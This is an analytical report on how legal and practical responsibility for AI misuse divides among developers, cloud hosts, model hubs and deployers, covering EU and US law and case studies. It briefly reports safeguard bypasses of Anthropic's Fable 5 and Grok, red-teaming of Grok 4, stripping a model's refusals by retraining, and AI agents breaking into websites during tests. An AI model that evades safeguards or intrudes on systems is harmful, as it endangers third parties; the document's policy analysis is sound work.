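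The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The rule therefore affects customers who are far from able to train a leading model quickly.

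This rule makes customer checks a condition of getting the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center does not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Similar conditions already applied to some sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Chinese buyers of chips such as the H200 must screen the chips' remote users.

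Exporters have a financial reason to take warning signs seriously. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a $140 million penalty in 2025 against an exporter that had "reason to know" it was breaking the rules.

It is uncertain whether the new rule would survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. The bureau can answer that the rule regulates the use of exported hardware, which existing law allows. That answer is stronger when the bureau refuses a license for new chips than when it tells a foreign host to stop renting out chips the host already owns.

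The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip restrictions, so whether it applies depends on where a customer is based and how much it rents. It does little for the owner of a hacked website, since a criminal in France could rent 5,000 chips without triggering it, and one in China could rent ten. Because the rule covers hardware sent abroad, it also does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia.

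### When a host becomes a "provider" in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that a developer remains the provider if it uploads its model to a site that another company hosts. Hugging Face therefore does not become a model's provider just by hosting it, nor does Amazon become the provider of Claude just by selling access to it on Bedrock.

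A host can become a provider by releasing its own model, as Google does with Gemini, by commissioning one and selling it under its own name, or by substantially changing someone else's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use computing power as a rough test of whether a change is substantial. A company generally becomes the provider of the modified version if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

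For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the changes would have to take more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who retrains a model for a few minutes to remove its refusals uses far less than this, as does a hub that retrains a model slightly before offering it. The test makes sense for deciding who should document a model's training, but is a poor guide to who has made the model more dangerous.

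A host that builds a chatbot or an agent on somebody else's model also becomes the provider of that system. A business that turns another company's system into a high-risk one, for example by using it to screen job applicants, becomes its provider under a provision the EU amended in 2026. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the original provider must then give the business technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such uses. The EU has delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

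The Act has a gap in how it covers managed model services. It places duties on providers, importers and distributors, but it defines importers and distributors as companies that supply AI systems. A host that sells access to another company's model, without building a system around it, may be none of the three. Under the Act, the developer must test the model and report serious incidents, even though the host chooses the model, runs it and earns money from it.

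The Act has even fewer rules on compute rental. It does not require a host to identify its customers, count the operations they use or report large training runs. A developer of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" from theft. A developer that rents this infrastructure will probably pass part of the duty to the host by contract. A company that supplies services for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs, but it is unclear whether renting out machines counts as such a service.

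A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires cloud companies to secure their own systems and report major incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. It would cover a break-in to Amazon's cloud, but ordinarily not a paying customer's use of that cloud to break into someone else's website.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 protects hosts from liability for what their customers store. A host keeps this protection as long as it does not know the material is illegal and removes it quickly once it finds out. When a victim seeks damages, the host can also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. Governments may not require a host to monitor everything its customers store, and a host does not lose protection merely by searching for illegal material on its own initiative.

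Every host must give people a way to report illegal content. A host is treated as knowing about the content if a careful host could recognize from the report, without a detailed legal examination, that it is illegal. A host that ignores such a report can no longer rely on the Act as a defense, but the victim still needs a claim under national law to get compensation. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also inform the authorities.

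These rules suit compute rental fairly well. Suppose a website owner sends a host the address of a rented machine and records showing that the machine has tried thousands of passwords on the site. Even though the host cannot read the customer's files, it can identify the customer, see that something is probably wrong, investigate, and suspend the machine.

The Act's rules on illegal content suit model files poorly. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks the law by itself or through its connection with an activity. A hub can recognize that a photograph of child abuse is illegal by looking at it. But a model file contains billions of numbers, and the same file can help one person repair a website and another break into it. A report that a model "can hack" does not show that storing it is illegal.

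Even the models of real people that Civitai banned are difficult cases. A sexual image made with one may be illegal, but the same file can also make ordinary portraits. A hub might reasonably conclude that a file is illegal if its description advertises sexual images of a named person. If the description is neutral, the hub would have to test the model or guess what people will do with it.

The Act's protection may not cover a model's answers. It applies when a host stores information that a customer provided, but a customer of a managed service provides only the prompt, and the host's machines generate the answer. The EU's highest court also held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) that a host loses its protection if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. A managed service chooses which models to offer and often filters their answers, but the filtering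 is automatic, and the service may never know what a particular answer contained.

The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries does not settle what would happen if Amazon ran Claude for a business customer's chatbot, because Google had published the summaries itself. Amazon could argue that the customer published the chatbot's answer. But that argument concerns who is responsible under national law, and it would still be hard to describe a newly generated answer as something the customer gave Amazon to store.

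### When helping a wrongdoer is unlawful in the United States

American law sometimes holds a company liable for knowingly helping someone else do wrong, which is called aiding and abetting. In three rulings since 2023, all unanimous in the result, the Supreme Court refused to hold suppliers liable just because they knew some customers were misusing their products.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal antiterrorism law because the group had used their sites to recruit and raise money. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in the wrong to help it succeed. The companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users and had no special connection with the attack, so failing to remove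 those supporters did not make them liable.

The Court said a supplier might still be liable if it provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells terrorists "such dangerous wares" that an attack is foreseeable. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company kept mailing a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice could use. The company was guilty of conspiracy because the size and pattern of the orders, together with its sales methods, showed that it had joined in the doctor's illegal sales.

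In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico argued that American gun makers had helped dealers sell weapons to its drug cartels. The makers allegedly knew that some dealers broke the law and kept supplying them. Indifference to a crime generally does not amount to aiding it, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers wanted the illegal sales to succeed. The makers sold to all dealers through the same distributors, and Mexico had not identified particular criminal dealers they had chosen to help.

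In the copyright case *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because its customers shared music illegally. Cox had received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in about two years and cut off only 32 customers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

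Under *Cox*, a service provider is liable for contributing to its customers' copyright infringement only if it intends the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can show intent in two ways, by proving that the company encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Ochoa writes that the majority seemingly rejected an older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

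Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* notes that Sotomayor would have relied on the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, as in the Twitter and gun cases. She also worried that the ruling would weaken companies' incentive to respond to complaints. Copyright law protects websites that remove infringing material when asked, but that protection is worth less to a company that would not be liable anyway.

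The three rulings would help a host that rents out machines on the same terms to everyone. If a shop warned the host that one of the host's customers was attacking the shop's website, and the host did nothing for a week, the shop would struggle to prove that the host had aided the attack. The shop's case would be stronger if the host had helped the attacker evade detection or had advertised to hackers that it ignores complaints.

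A managed model service has a weaker legal position, because it can supply the skill needed for an attack as well as the machine. Still, a general model has so many lawful uses that it would be hard to describe the service as tailored to crime. A model with fewer safeguards against hacking is closer to the morphine in *Direct Sales*. Selling it to verified security firms would be ordinary business, but continuing to sell it to a customer whose prompts clearly described attacks on hospitals could be evidence that the host had joined in.

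The Twitter and gun cases depended on particular federal statutes, and *Cox* concerned only copyright, so state courts may define aiding and abetting more broadly. A victim can also sue the host for negligence, which requires carelessness but no intention to help the wrongdoer. But the host could answer that it had no duty to protect strangers from its customers, and a hacked shop would face the same limit on recovering purely financial losses as in a suit against the developer.

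### Does Section 230 protect a company that hosts another's model?

Section 230's protection applies only when a claim treats a website as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It does not cover intellectual property claims, so it could not have helped Cox.

When someone sues a model hub over a model that another person uploaded, the hub has a good argument that Section 230 protects it. The uploader provided the information, and Section 230 has long protected websites from claims similar to the claim that the hub should have removed the model. The argument is weaker if the hub helped make the model or runs it for visitors.

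Whether Section 230 protects a managed service depends on who created the answer. Amazon could argue that Anthropic trained the model and the user wrote the prompt, so both the content and the request came from others. The victim would reply that no person wrote the answer before Amazon's machines produced it. Section 230 does not protect a company responsible for creating content even "in part". In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a website that had materially contributed to the illegality of its users' posts.

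Amazon has a better argument for Section 230 protection than a developer does, because a host that runs a model unchanged did not shape what the model writes. The argument would be weaker if the host had retrained the model or removed its safeguards. At a 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover content generated by AI, but the Court decided the case without ruling on that question.

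Section 230 may not protect a host when an agent breaks into a website, because the website's owner is complaining about an intrusion rather than something the host published. The host would then have to rely more on the limits of negligence and aiding-and-abetting liability.

Congress has imposed one narrow duty to remove content. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives sites built around users' content 48 hours from a valid request to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, that was published without the subject's consent. A hub with a public image gallery may have to comply, but the act does not cover the models that make such images.

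### Duties for each kind of hosting

| Kind of hosting | Duty | Trigger | Source of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rental in the US | No general duty to identify customers or report training runs | None | The 2024 federal proposal is not in force, and SB 1047 was vetoed |
| Compute rental outside the US, using advanced American chips | Check who owns the customers and get a license | More than 12 million units of processing performance for companies based in China, Macau or arms-embargoed countries | US export rule of November 2026 |
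| Compute rental in the EU | Secure its own systems and report major incidents; accept reports of illegal content | A major security incident; a sufficiently clear report | NIS2 Directive; Digital Services Act |
| Managed model service in the US | No specific duty to monitor another company's model; must not knowingly take part in a customer's wrong | Conscious, culpable help | *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*; *Cox* for copyright |
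| Managed model service in the EU | The developer's duties, if the host counts as the provider | Selling the model as its own, or modifying it with over a third of the original computing power | AI Act and the Commission's guidelines |
| Model hub in the US | Remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours, if it is a covered site | A valid request | Take It Down Act |
| Model hub in the EU | Accept reports and act quickly on illegal content to keep its protection | Knowledge that the content is illegal | Digital Services Act |

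## How should the work be divided between developer and host?

Because the law gives hosts few specific tasks, developers and hosts mostly divide the work by contract. The people a model might harm have no part in those negotiations, so a fair division needs a basis other than the two companies' convenience.

### Control, information, cost and profit

One option is to give each task to the company that controls the relevant part of the system. The developer trains the model, so it should train it to refuse to help with crimes. The host of a managed model service runs the model, so the host should be ready to shut it off. No company would be given a task it can't do, but companies can often choose how much they control. If a host moved its customers from a managed service to rented machines, it would have less control and therefore fewer duties, although the public would be no safer.

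Dividing the work by information gives each task to whoever knows most about the danger. A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer control the copies, but it can still warn people about a weakness it discovers. But companies can avoid learning about a danger, for instance by deleting records that might reveal abuse.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. This rule gives companies a reason to find the least expensive precaution. But applying it requires cost figures that perhaps nobody has, and each company has a motive to exaggerate its own costs. The cheapest precaution may also fall to a small deployer that can barely afford it.

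The last principle is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for the harm it does, because it is unfair for strangers to bear the risk while others collect the gains. Courts use similar reasoning to help justify making employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. But the company that earns the most may be unable to prevent the harm. Many AI developers also lose money, so revenue is a better measure than profit. Even if payments were based on revenue, a volunteer who published a dangerous model for free would owe nothing.

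### Two published divisions of the work

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of California, Berkeley, adapts voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. It recommends that an organization take on a task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The opportunity to develop that ability also counts, so a host that could build a monitoring system can't avoid responsibility for monitoring by declining to build one.

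This test can give the same task to both the developer and the host. Some duplication is useful because one company may catch what the other misses, but each may also assume the other is watching. The profile is mainly for developers and doesn't designate anyone to settle who does what.

Partnership on AI is more specific in its guidance on open-weight models, naming a main actor for many safeguards and a secondary one to support or adapt the work. For example, developers should filter the training data, with support from companies that adapt the model. Hosting services should moderate the models they offer and enforce their own terms. They should also monitor use directly when they run a model for users. Monitoring may be impossible if they only offer the model for download, so in that case they should act on reports of abuse and make harmful versions harder to find.

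The guidance also suggests that hubs could review a model's documentation before publishing it, but warns that this might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. Its map of the supply chain includes app stores and the cloud companies that supply computing power, but it names neither as an actor for any safeguard. Leaving them out makes sense for a cloud host that cannot read its customers' work, but is harder to justify for an app store, which can refuse to distribute a harmful app.

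### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies already divide security work with their customers under a standard arrangement called the shared responsibility model. The host protects its buildings, machines and underlying software, and the customer protects its own data, passwords and settings. The host has failed if an intruder breaks into the data center, and the customer has failed if it puts a database online without a password. The division works well because both parties to the contract know what they must do to keep the customer's data safe.

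In an article for ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, ShanShan Pa applies the model to AI. The developer is like a car manufacturer, the platform that supplies the AI is like a dealership or rental company, and the customer is like a driver. The platform passes the developer's rules on to customers and provides filters and logs to prevent misuse. The driver obeys traffic laws and keeps the passengers safe. The comparison has no separate role for pedestrians, who have no contract with any of the three.

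The same gap appears in contracts. The service terms of AWS (2026) require customers to ensure that their use of AI, including other companies' models, is lawful. This is reasonable when the customer is honest, but when the customer is a criminal, it makes the attacker responsible for protecting the victim. A division of work for AI would need a separate list of tasks that benefit outsiders, such as answering reports from people without an account, preserving evidence and stopping an attack in progress. The developer and host could still negotiate who does each task, but at least one of them would have to do it.

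### Amazon and Claude Mythos

Amazon and Anthropic presented their release of Claude Mythos Preview as a joint effort. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described "a deliberately cautious approach" that gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers. Only organizations on an allow-list of approved customers could use the model, and AWS staff contacted them directly. AWS also offered these customers encryption with their own keys, isolated networks and detailed logs. The allow-list did more to protect everyone else than these controls, which mainly protected the customers' systems. Because the announcement attributed the priorities to both companies, an organization left off the list could not easily tell which company to complain to.

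According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, customers of the June version had to accept their agreement with AWS, AWS's service terms and Anthropic's license. AWS classified the model as a "Beta Service", which lets AWS suspend a customer at any time, supply the model without warranties and limit its liability to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's license, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, lets Anthropic suspend customers suspected of breaking the rules and ask customers to verify their identity and how they use the model.

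Either company could therefore cut off a dangerous customer, which protects the public if one of them misses something. But these terms allow them to act without requiring it. The division also varies within Bedrock, where Anthropic is the legal seller of Claude but AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models.

Anthropic and AWS have already moved human review of Fable's prompts and answers from the developer to the host. When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on June 9, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which could have people review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock was valuable because it was neutral ground between businesses and developers. Healthcare companies worried that their privacy agreements covered AWS but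 not Anthropic. By November, AWS itself was doing the human review for Fable and sharing no content with Anthropic.

The change gave customers more privacy but left Anthropic unable to see misuse on Bedrock directly. The public loses little if AWS investigates well and tells Anthropic what it learns. An earlier policy let AWS share the results of its automated checks with developers without sharing prompts, which is a sensible compromise.

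Amazon also tested Anthropic's safeguards, and on June 11 it told US officials that its researchers had found a way around those on Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies contacted the government too, and the order that led Anthropic to withdraw both models came the next day. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and also blocked more harmless requests.

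Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the company considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models. She added that AWS's testers had helped Anthropic improve Fable's protections. It is unusual for a host to accept so clearly that it owes something to the public.

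However, Amazon kept offering Fable on Bedrock until Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw it. Amazon could have paused its own sales if it thought the danger was urgent enough to call the White House at night, while reporting it to Anthropic might have been enough if it thought the danger was minor. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses, which should help a host decide whom to tell and how quickly.

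### Grok on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft has used its position as host to delay a model. In May 2025 it announced that its Azure cloud would offer Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI. Days earlier, Grok had inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft strikes deal with Musk to host Grok AI* reported that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Microsoft added its own content filters and management tools to Grok 3, so business customers got a more restricted product than users of X, Musk's social network.

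Microsoft was slower with Grok 4, which xAI launched in July, just after the Grok chatbot had praised Hitler on X. Microsoft's testers spent that month trying to make the model misbehave, and an unnamed source called some early results "very ugly", as relayed by Dataconomy (2025). Microsoft then planned a private preview for selected business customers, according to *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025).

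Microsoft later opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers, Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. In a statement carried by the Polish technology site CentrumXP, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI on safety for a month and had turned on its own content filter by default.

This is a good example of a host using what it controls. Microsoft could test Grok, add a filter and make xAI wait for access to its customers, though it could not retrain the model. The delay did not help people affected by Grok on X, where the model was already available. Outsiders cannot judge how much safer the Azure version became, because the evidence comes from unnamed insiders and Microsoft.

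### The Grok image scandal

In December 2025, people began using Grok on X to remove the clothes from photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children. They could post the results in replies to the person in the picture. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) cites an estimate that requests reached 6,700 an hour. The abuse was foreseeable, because Grok had already drawn criticism that summer for sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift.

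Musk initially put the responsibility on users. Lacsina reports in *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable — but regulators aren’t convinced* that he warned anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content that they would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X suspended some accounts, then limited image generation on X to paying users. It didn't add technical barriers until about two weeks into the controversy, and some users still got around them. By the time X added them, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and British regulators had opened an investigation.

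No outside cloud host is known to have intervened. xAI runs Grok largely in its own data centers and also owned X, so it was the developer, the main host and the deployer. Microsoft was selling Grok's language models but not the image tool on X, so withdrawing those models would have put pressure on xAI without directly stopping the images.

The app stores had more influence. In January, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem, in a request published by Senator Ron Wyden's office. Neither company answered publicly at first, but Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok, according to a letter to the senators described in MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). A passage quoted by MacTech (2026) shows that Apple decided X had "substantially resolved" its violations but rejected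 an update to the Grok app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported that Apple approved a later version.

Under all four principles, xAI should have acted first. It controlled the image tool, received the complaints, could have switched the tool off with little disruption, and earned money from the subscribers who kept access. DiResta and Szóka note that Google had disabled image generation of people in Gemini while it fixed a much less harmful problem. Apple's conditional threat was a reasonable backup, since an immediate ban would also have blocked every lawful use of the apps. But because Apple made the threat in private, victims could not know that anyone was pressing xAI or judge whether the changes were sufficient.

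### When the host owns part of the developer

A host that owns shares in a developer has more to lose from suspending that developer's models. Suppose a host earns $20 million a month from selling a model and owns 15% of its developer. If suspending the model for a month would reduce the developer's value by $2 billion, the host would lose $300 million on its shares, fifteen times what it would lose in sales.

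Ownership also gives the host a reason to prevent a disaster that could ruin the developer. That reason is limited, because shareholders can generally lose no more than their investment, however much harm the public suffers. A developer's spending on computing gives the host a similar reason. Anthropic must pay Amazon the amount it committed whether or not it uses the capacity, so a short suspension would not reduce what it owes. But if Anthropic failed, Amazon might never collect the full amount.

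Amazon's call to the government shows that a large investment doesn't always keep a host quiet. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration about the bypass. But Amazon also invests in OpenAI, develops its own models and sells cloud services to the government, so its financial interests did not all favor Anthropic.

Microsoft's record is also ambiguous. It usually offers new models from OpenAI, which it partly owns, on the day they launch, but it delayed Grok 4 for extra testing. That could be favoritism, but Harikrishnan notes that Microsoft also added a DeepSeek model in record time, and it has no known stake in DeepSeek. Grok's behavior is enough to explain the delay.

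Financial ties are therefore a reason to have someone else check the host's decisions, not proof that those decisions are wrong. A host could let its safety staff suspend a model without approval from the executives who manage its investments, and could pay an outside evaluator to test models from developers it partly owns. The same precautions would help when the host competes with the developer and might gain from exaggerating a danger. A host that supplies much of a developer's computing also has more influence over the developer than an ordinary reseller does, so under the OECD's test it should do more to get the developer to fix a problem.

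### An invented fraud on a managed service

Suppose a small deployer sells a tool that writes and sends marketing emails, using a model that it buys through a host's managed service. A user signs up as a bakery and sends 50,000 emails that appear to come from a bank. Two hundred recipients lose an average of $1,500 each, or $300,000 in total. Three of the principles would divide the work as follows:

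| Step | By control | By information | By lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the fraud** | | | |
| Train and test the model to refuse fraud | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Verify the user before allowing bulk email | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Screen each prompt and answer | Host | Deployer | Host |
| Look for the same scam across several deployers | Host | Host | Host |
| **After the fraud** | | | |
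| Close the user's account | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Warn everyone who received the emails | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Suspend the deployer if it does nothing | Host | Host | Host |
| Repair the safeguard that failed | Developer | Host | Developer |

The principles conflict on two steps. The host can screen every answer and use one filter for all its customers, but only the deployer knows when a sender that claims to be a bakery is writing as a bank. The deployer should therefore tell the host what kind of business each bulk sender claims to be. After the fraud, only the developer can retrain the model, but the host may have the only stored prompts. The host should send the developer a description of the fraud method, or examples without personal details.

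Minimizing total cost sometimes requires more than one company to act. Suppose a similar fraud would otherwise cause $300,000 in losses every year. If the deployer spends $20,000 on identity checks that prevent 60% of the losses, $120,000 in losses remains. If the host then spends $50,000 reviewing this deployer's suspicious traffic and prevents half of the remainder, it prevents another $60,000 in losses. The developer could retrain the model for $200,000, which might prevent 30% of what is left, or only $18,000. But retraining would also protect the customers of every other deployer. With 100 similar deployers, it would prevent $1.8 million in losses, so all three companies should act.

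Under the profit principle, the deployer would have to take every step in the table if it earned the most from the fraudster. That is unworkable because the deployer cannot retrain the model. The principle is more useful for dividing the compensation owed to victims. If the fraudster paid $1,000, of which the deployer kept $700, the developer $240 and the host $60, then the deployer would owe the victims $210,000, the developer $72,000 and the host $18,000.

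Those shares would be fair only if the companies had been equally careful. If the host had ignored a bank's warning for a week while most of the victims lost their money, $18,000 would be far too little for it to pay. A better rule would make a careless company pay for the losses it could have prevented, and divide any loss that reasonable care would not have prevented in proportion to the companies' earnings. If the small deployer could not pay its share, the developer and the host could cover the shortfall in proportion to their earnings, since the victims had even less say than those two companies in choosing the deployer.

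## Where should the responsibility stop?

Dividing a victim's losses among the companies that supplied a model makes sense only if those companies should pay something. Many critics doubt that they should, at least for harms that a supplier did not intend and could not easily have prevented. Others worry more about what companies would do to avoid paying, such as monitoring every customer or refusing lawful work.

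### Is a model like a computer?

Before Amin Vahdat compared AI developers with computer makers, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made a similar argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never help anyone do harm, and that its maker doesn't get in trouble when someone uses it to commit a crime. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, for example in medicine, but not the training of models.

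It is reasonable not to hold a laptop maker responsible for fraud committed with its laptops. The maker usually has no part in what happens after the sale, the laptop contributes no knowledge of how to commit fraud, and no change to its design would stop fraud without ruining the laptop for everyone else.

A company that only rents out machines is in a similar position, except that it can switch them off. A developer's position is different because its model can supply much of the skill needed for a crime, as in the $5,000 campaign. The developer can also train the model to refuse some requests while keeping most of its uses.

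Makers of general tools sometimes restrict a specific harmful use. Many color copiers, and image editors such as Photoshop, detect banknotes and block copying them. Honest customers rarely notice, and few people would conclude that Adobe should be liable for every forged document. The comparison with computers is therefore a good reason not to hold developers liable for every crime, but it is a weak objection to requiring a cheap precaution against a serious one.

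Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. This argument was more plausible in 2023, when most models only produced text or images. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face during a test. Howard could call the test a use, but then a law that regulates uses would also have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories.

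### The context a developer cannot see

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton University, pointed out that a fraudulent email can be identical to an honest one. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model is not given. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only if it refused to write honest ones too.

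Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They allowed a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Safety engineers have traditionally worked the same way, assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" concerns about the model itself, such as whether it could evade human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts several of their points but argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where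 people use it.

The argument that a model has too little context to recognize misuse is weaker for agents than for the chatbots of 2024. A model that writes one email gets almost no information about the scheme behind it, but an agent that spends 23 hours breaking into a shop has access to the login page, the failed attempts and the customer records. The agent still can't confirm a hacker's claim that the shop's owner approved the attack, so the deployer has to check that.

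Narayanan and Kapoor thought that suppliers still had responsibilities. An investigator who can examine hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack has come to light, has much more information than a model judging a single request. They therefore proposed that anyone who hosts a model should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also thought that developers, who profit from beneficial uses, should morally bear some of the cost of harmful ones. In their view, hosts and deployers should do more of the work because they know more than developers about the context in which a model is used.

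### Identity checks and lawful customers

More monitoring means more intrusion on people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued against broad know-your-customer rules for AI by pointing to American banks, which must report every cash transaction over $10,000 and record the customer's identity. In one year, according to Cato, this system cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

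Criminals responded to the reporting rule by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. Criminals using AI could split an attack among several accounts and suppliers, or use a downloaded model. Honest customers would find it harder to avoid the burden. A security company might have to describe its clients' unpatched flaws to the developer, and a thief who stole thousands of these descriptions would have a list of targets. Cato also expects researchers and journalists to stop asking legitimate questions about hacking if they know someone is recording their questions.

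Arithmetic supports part of this case by showing that the same check is far more useful when a service applies it only to a small, risky group. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them criminals, and an automated check that flags 99% of criminals and 1% of honest users. The check will flag 99 criminals and 9,999 honest people, so about 99% of its warnings will be wrong. Now suppose that all 100 criminals are among 10,000 users who want to build attack tools. If the service checks only those users, it will flag 99 criminals and 99 honest people, so only half of its warnings will be wrong.

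The banking figures are limited as evidence because they leave out any investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the reports deterred. Cato would rather try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security first. Those measures would help, but penalties do little to deter a hacker whom American police cannot arrest, and Cato itself notes that American subpoenas have little effect in some countries.

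One of Cato's examples also supports checks on some customers. A ransomware gang and a tester working for a rural hospital might both ask a model to map a network's exposed services, and only information about the users would distinguish them. Cato expects the gang to lie, but a supplier could contact the hospital to check the claim, so lying on a form would not be enough.

Cato accepts identity checks when a developer gives a small group early access to its most capable systems, so the dispute is over everyone else. The case for checking identity is strongest when a customer wants a dangerous ability that the public version blocks, as in Anthropic's verification program. For ordinary customers, a host can look for sudden changes in an account's behavior and delete the account's records after a short period. Letting businesses keep the records in their own accounts, as Anthropic's Enterprise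 Frontier Safeguards does, also avoids creating one large store that thieves could target.

### Rules that only giants can afford

Compliance costs burden small companies most. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue and 25% for one with $20 million.

Howard's larger concern was political power. In 2023 he was responding to a group, including people connected to OpenAI and Google, that had proposed safety standards and possible licensing for the most advanced models. He reasoned that since nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, regulators would limit the public to restricted services. People inside a few companies would keep the full models and use them to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Everyone else who wanted power would then try to steal the models or gain control of the companies.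 He thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and the companies it regulated would have a strong incentive to capture it.

Parts of this prediction look sound. Developers do use models internally that are stronger than anything they sell, and organizations did lobby Anthropic for access to Mythos. But the laws in force in the EU and California do not create the licensing system Howard feared. California's revenue threshold puts most of the burden on the companies whose power worried him. Requiring them to disclose what their internal models can do would also reduce the secrecy that gives insiders an advantage.

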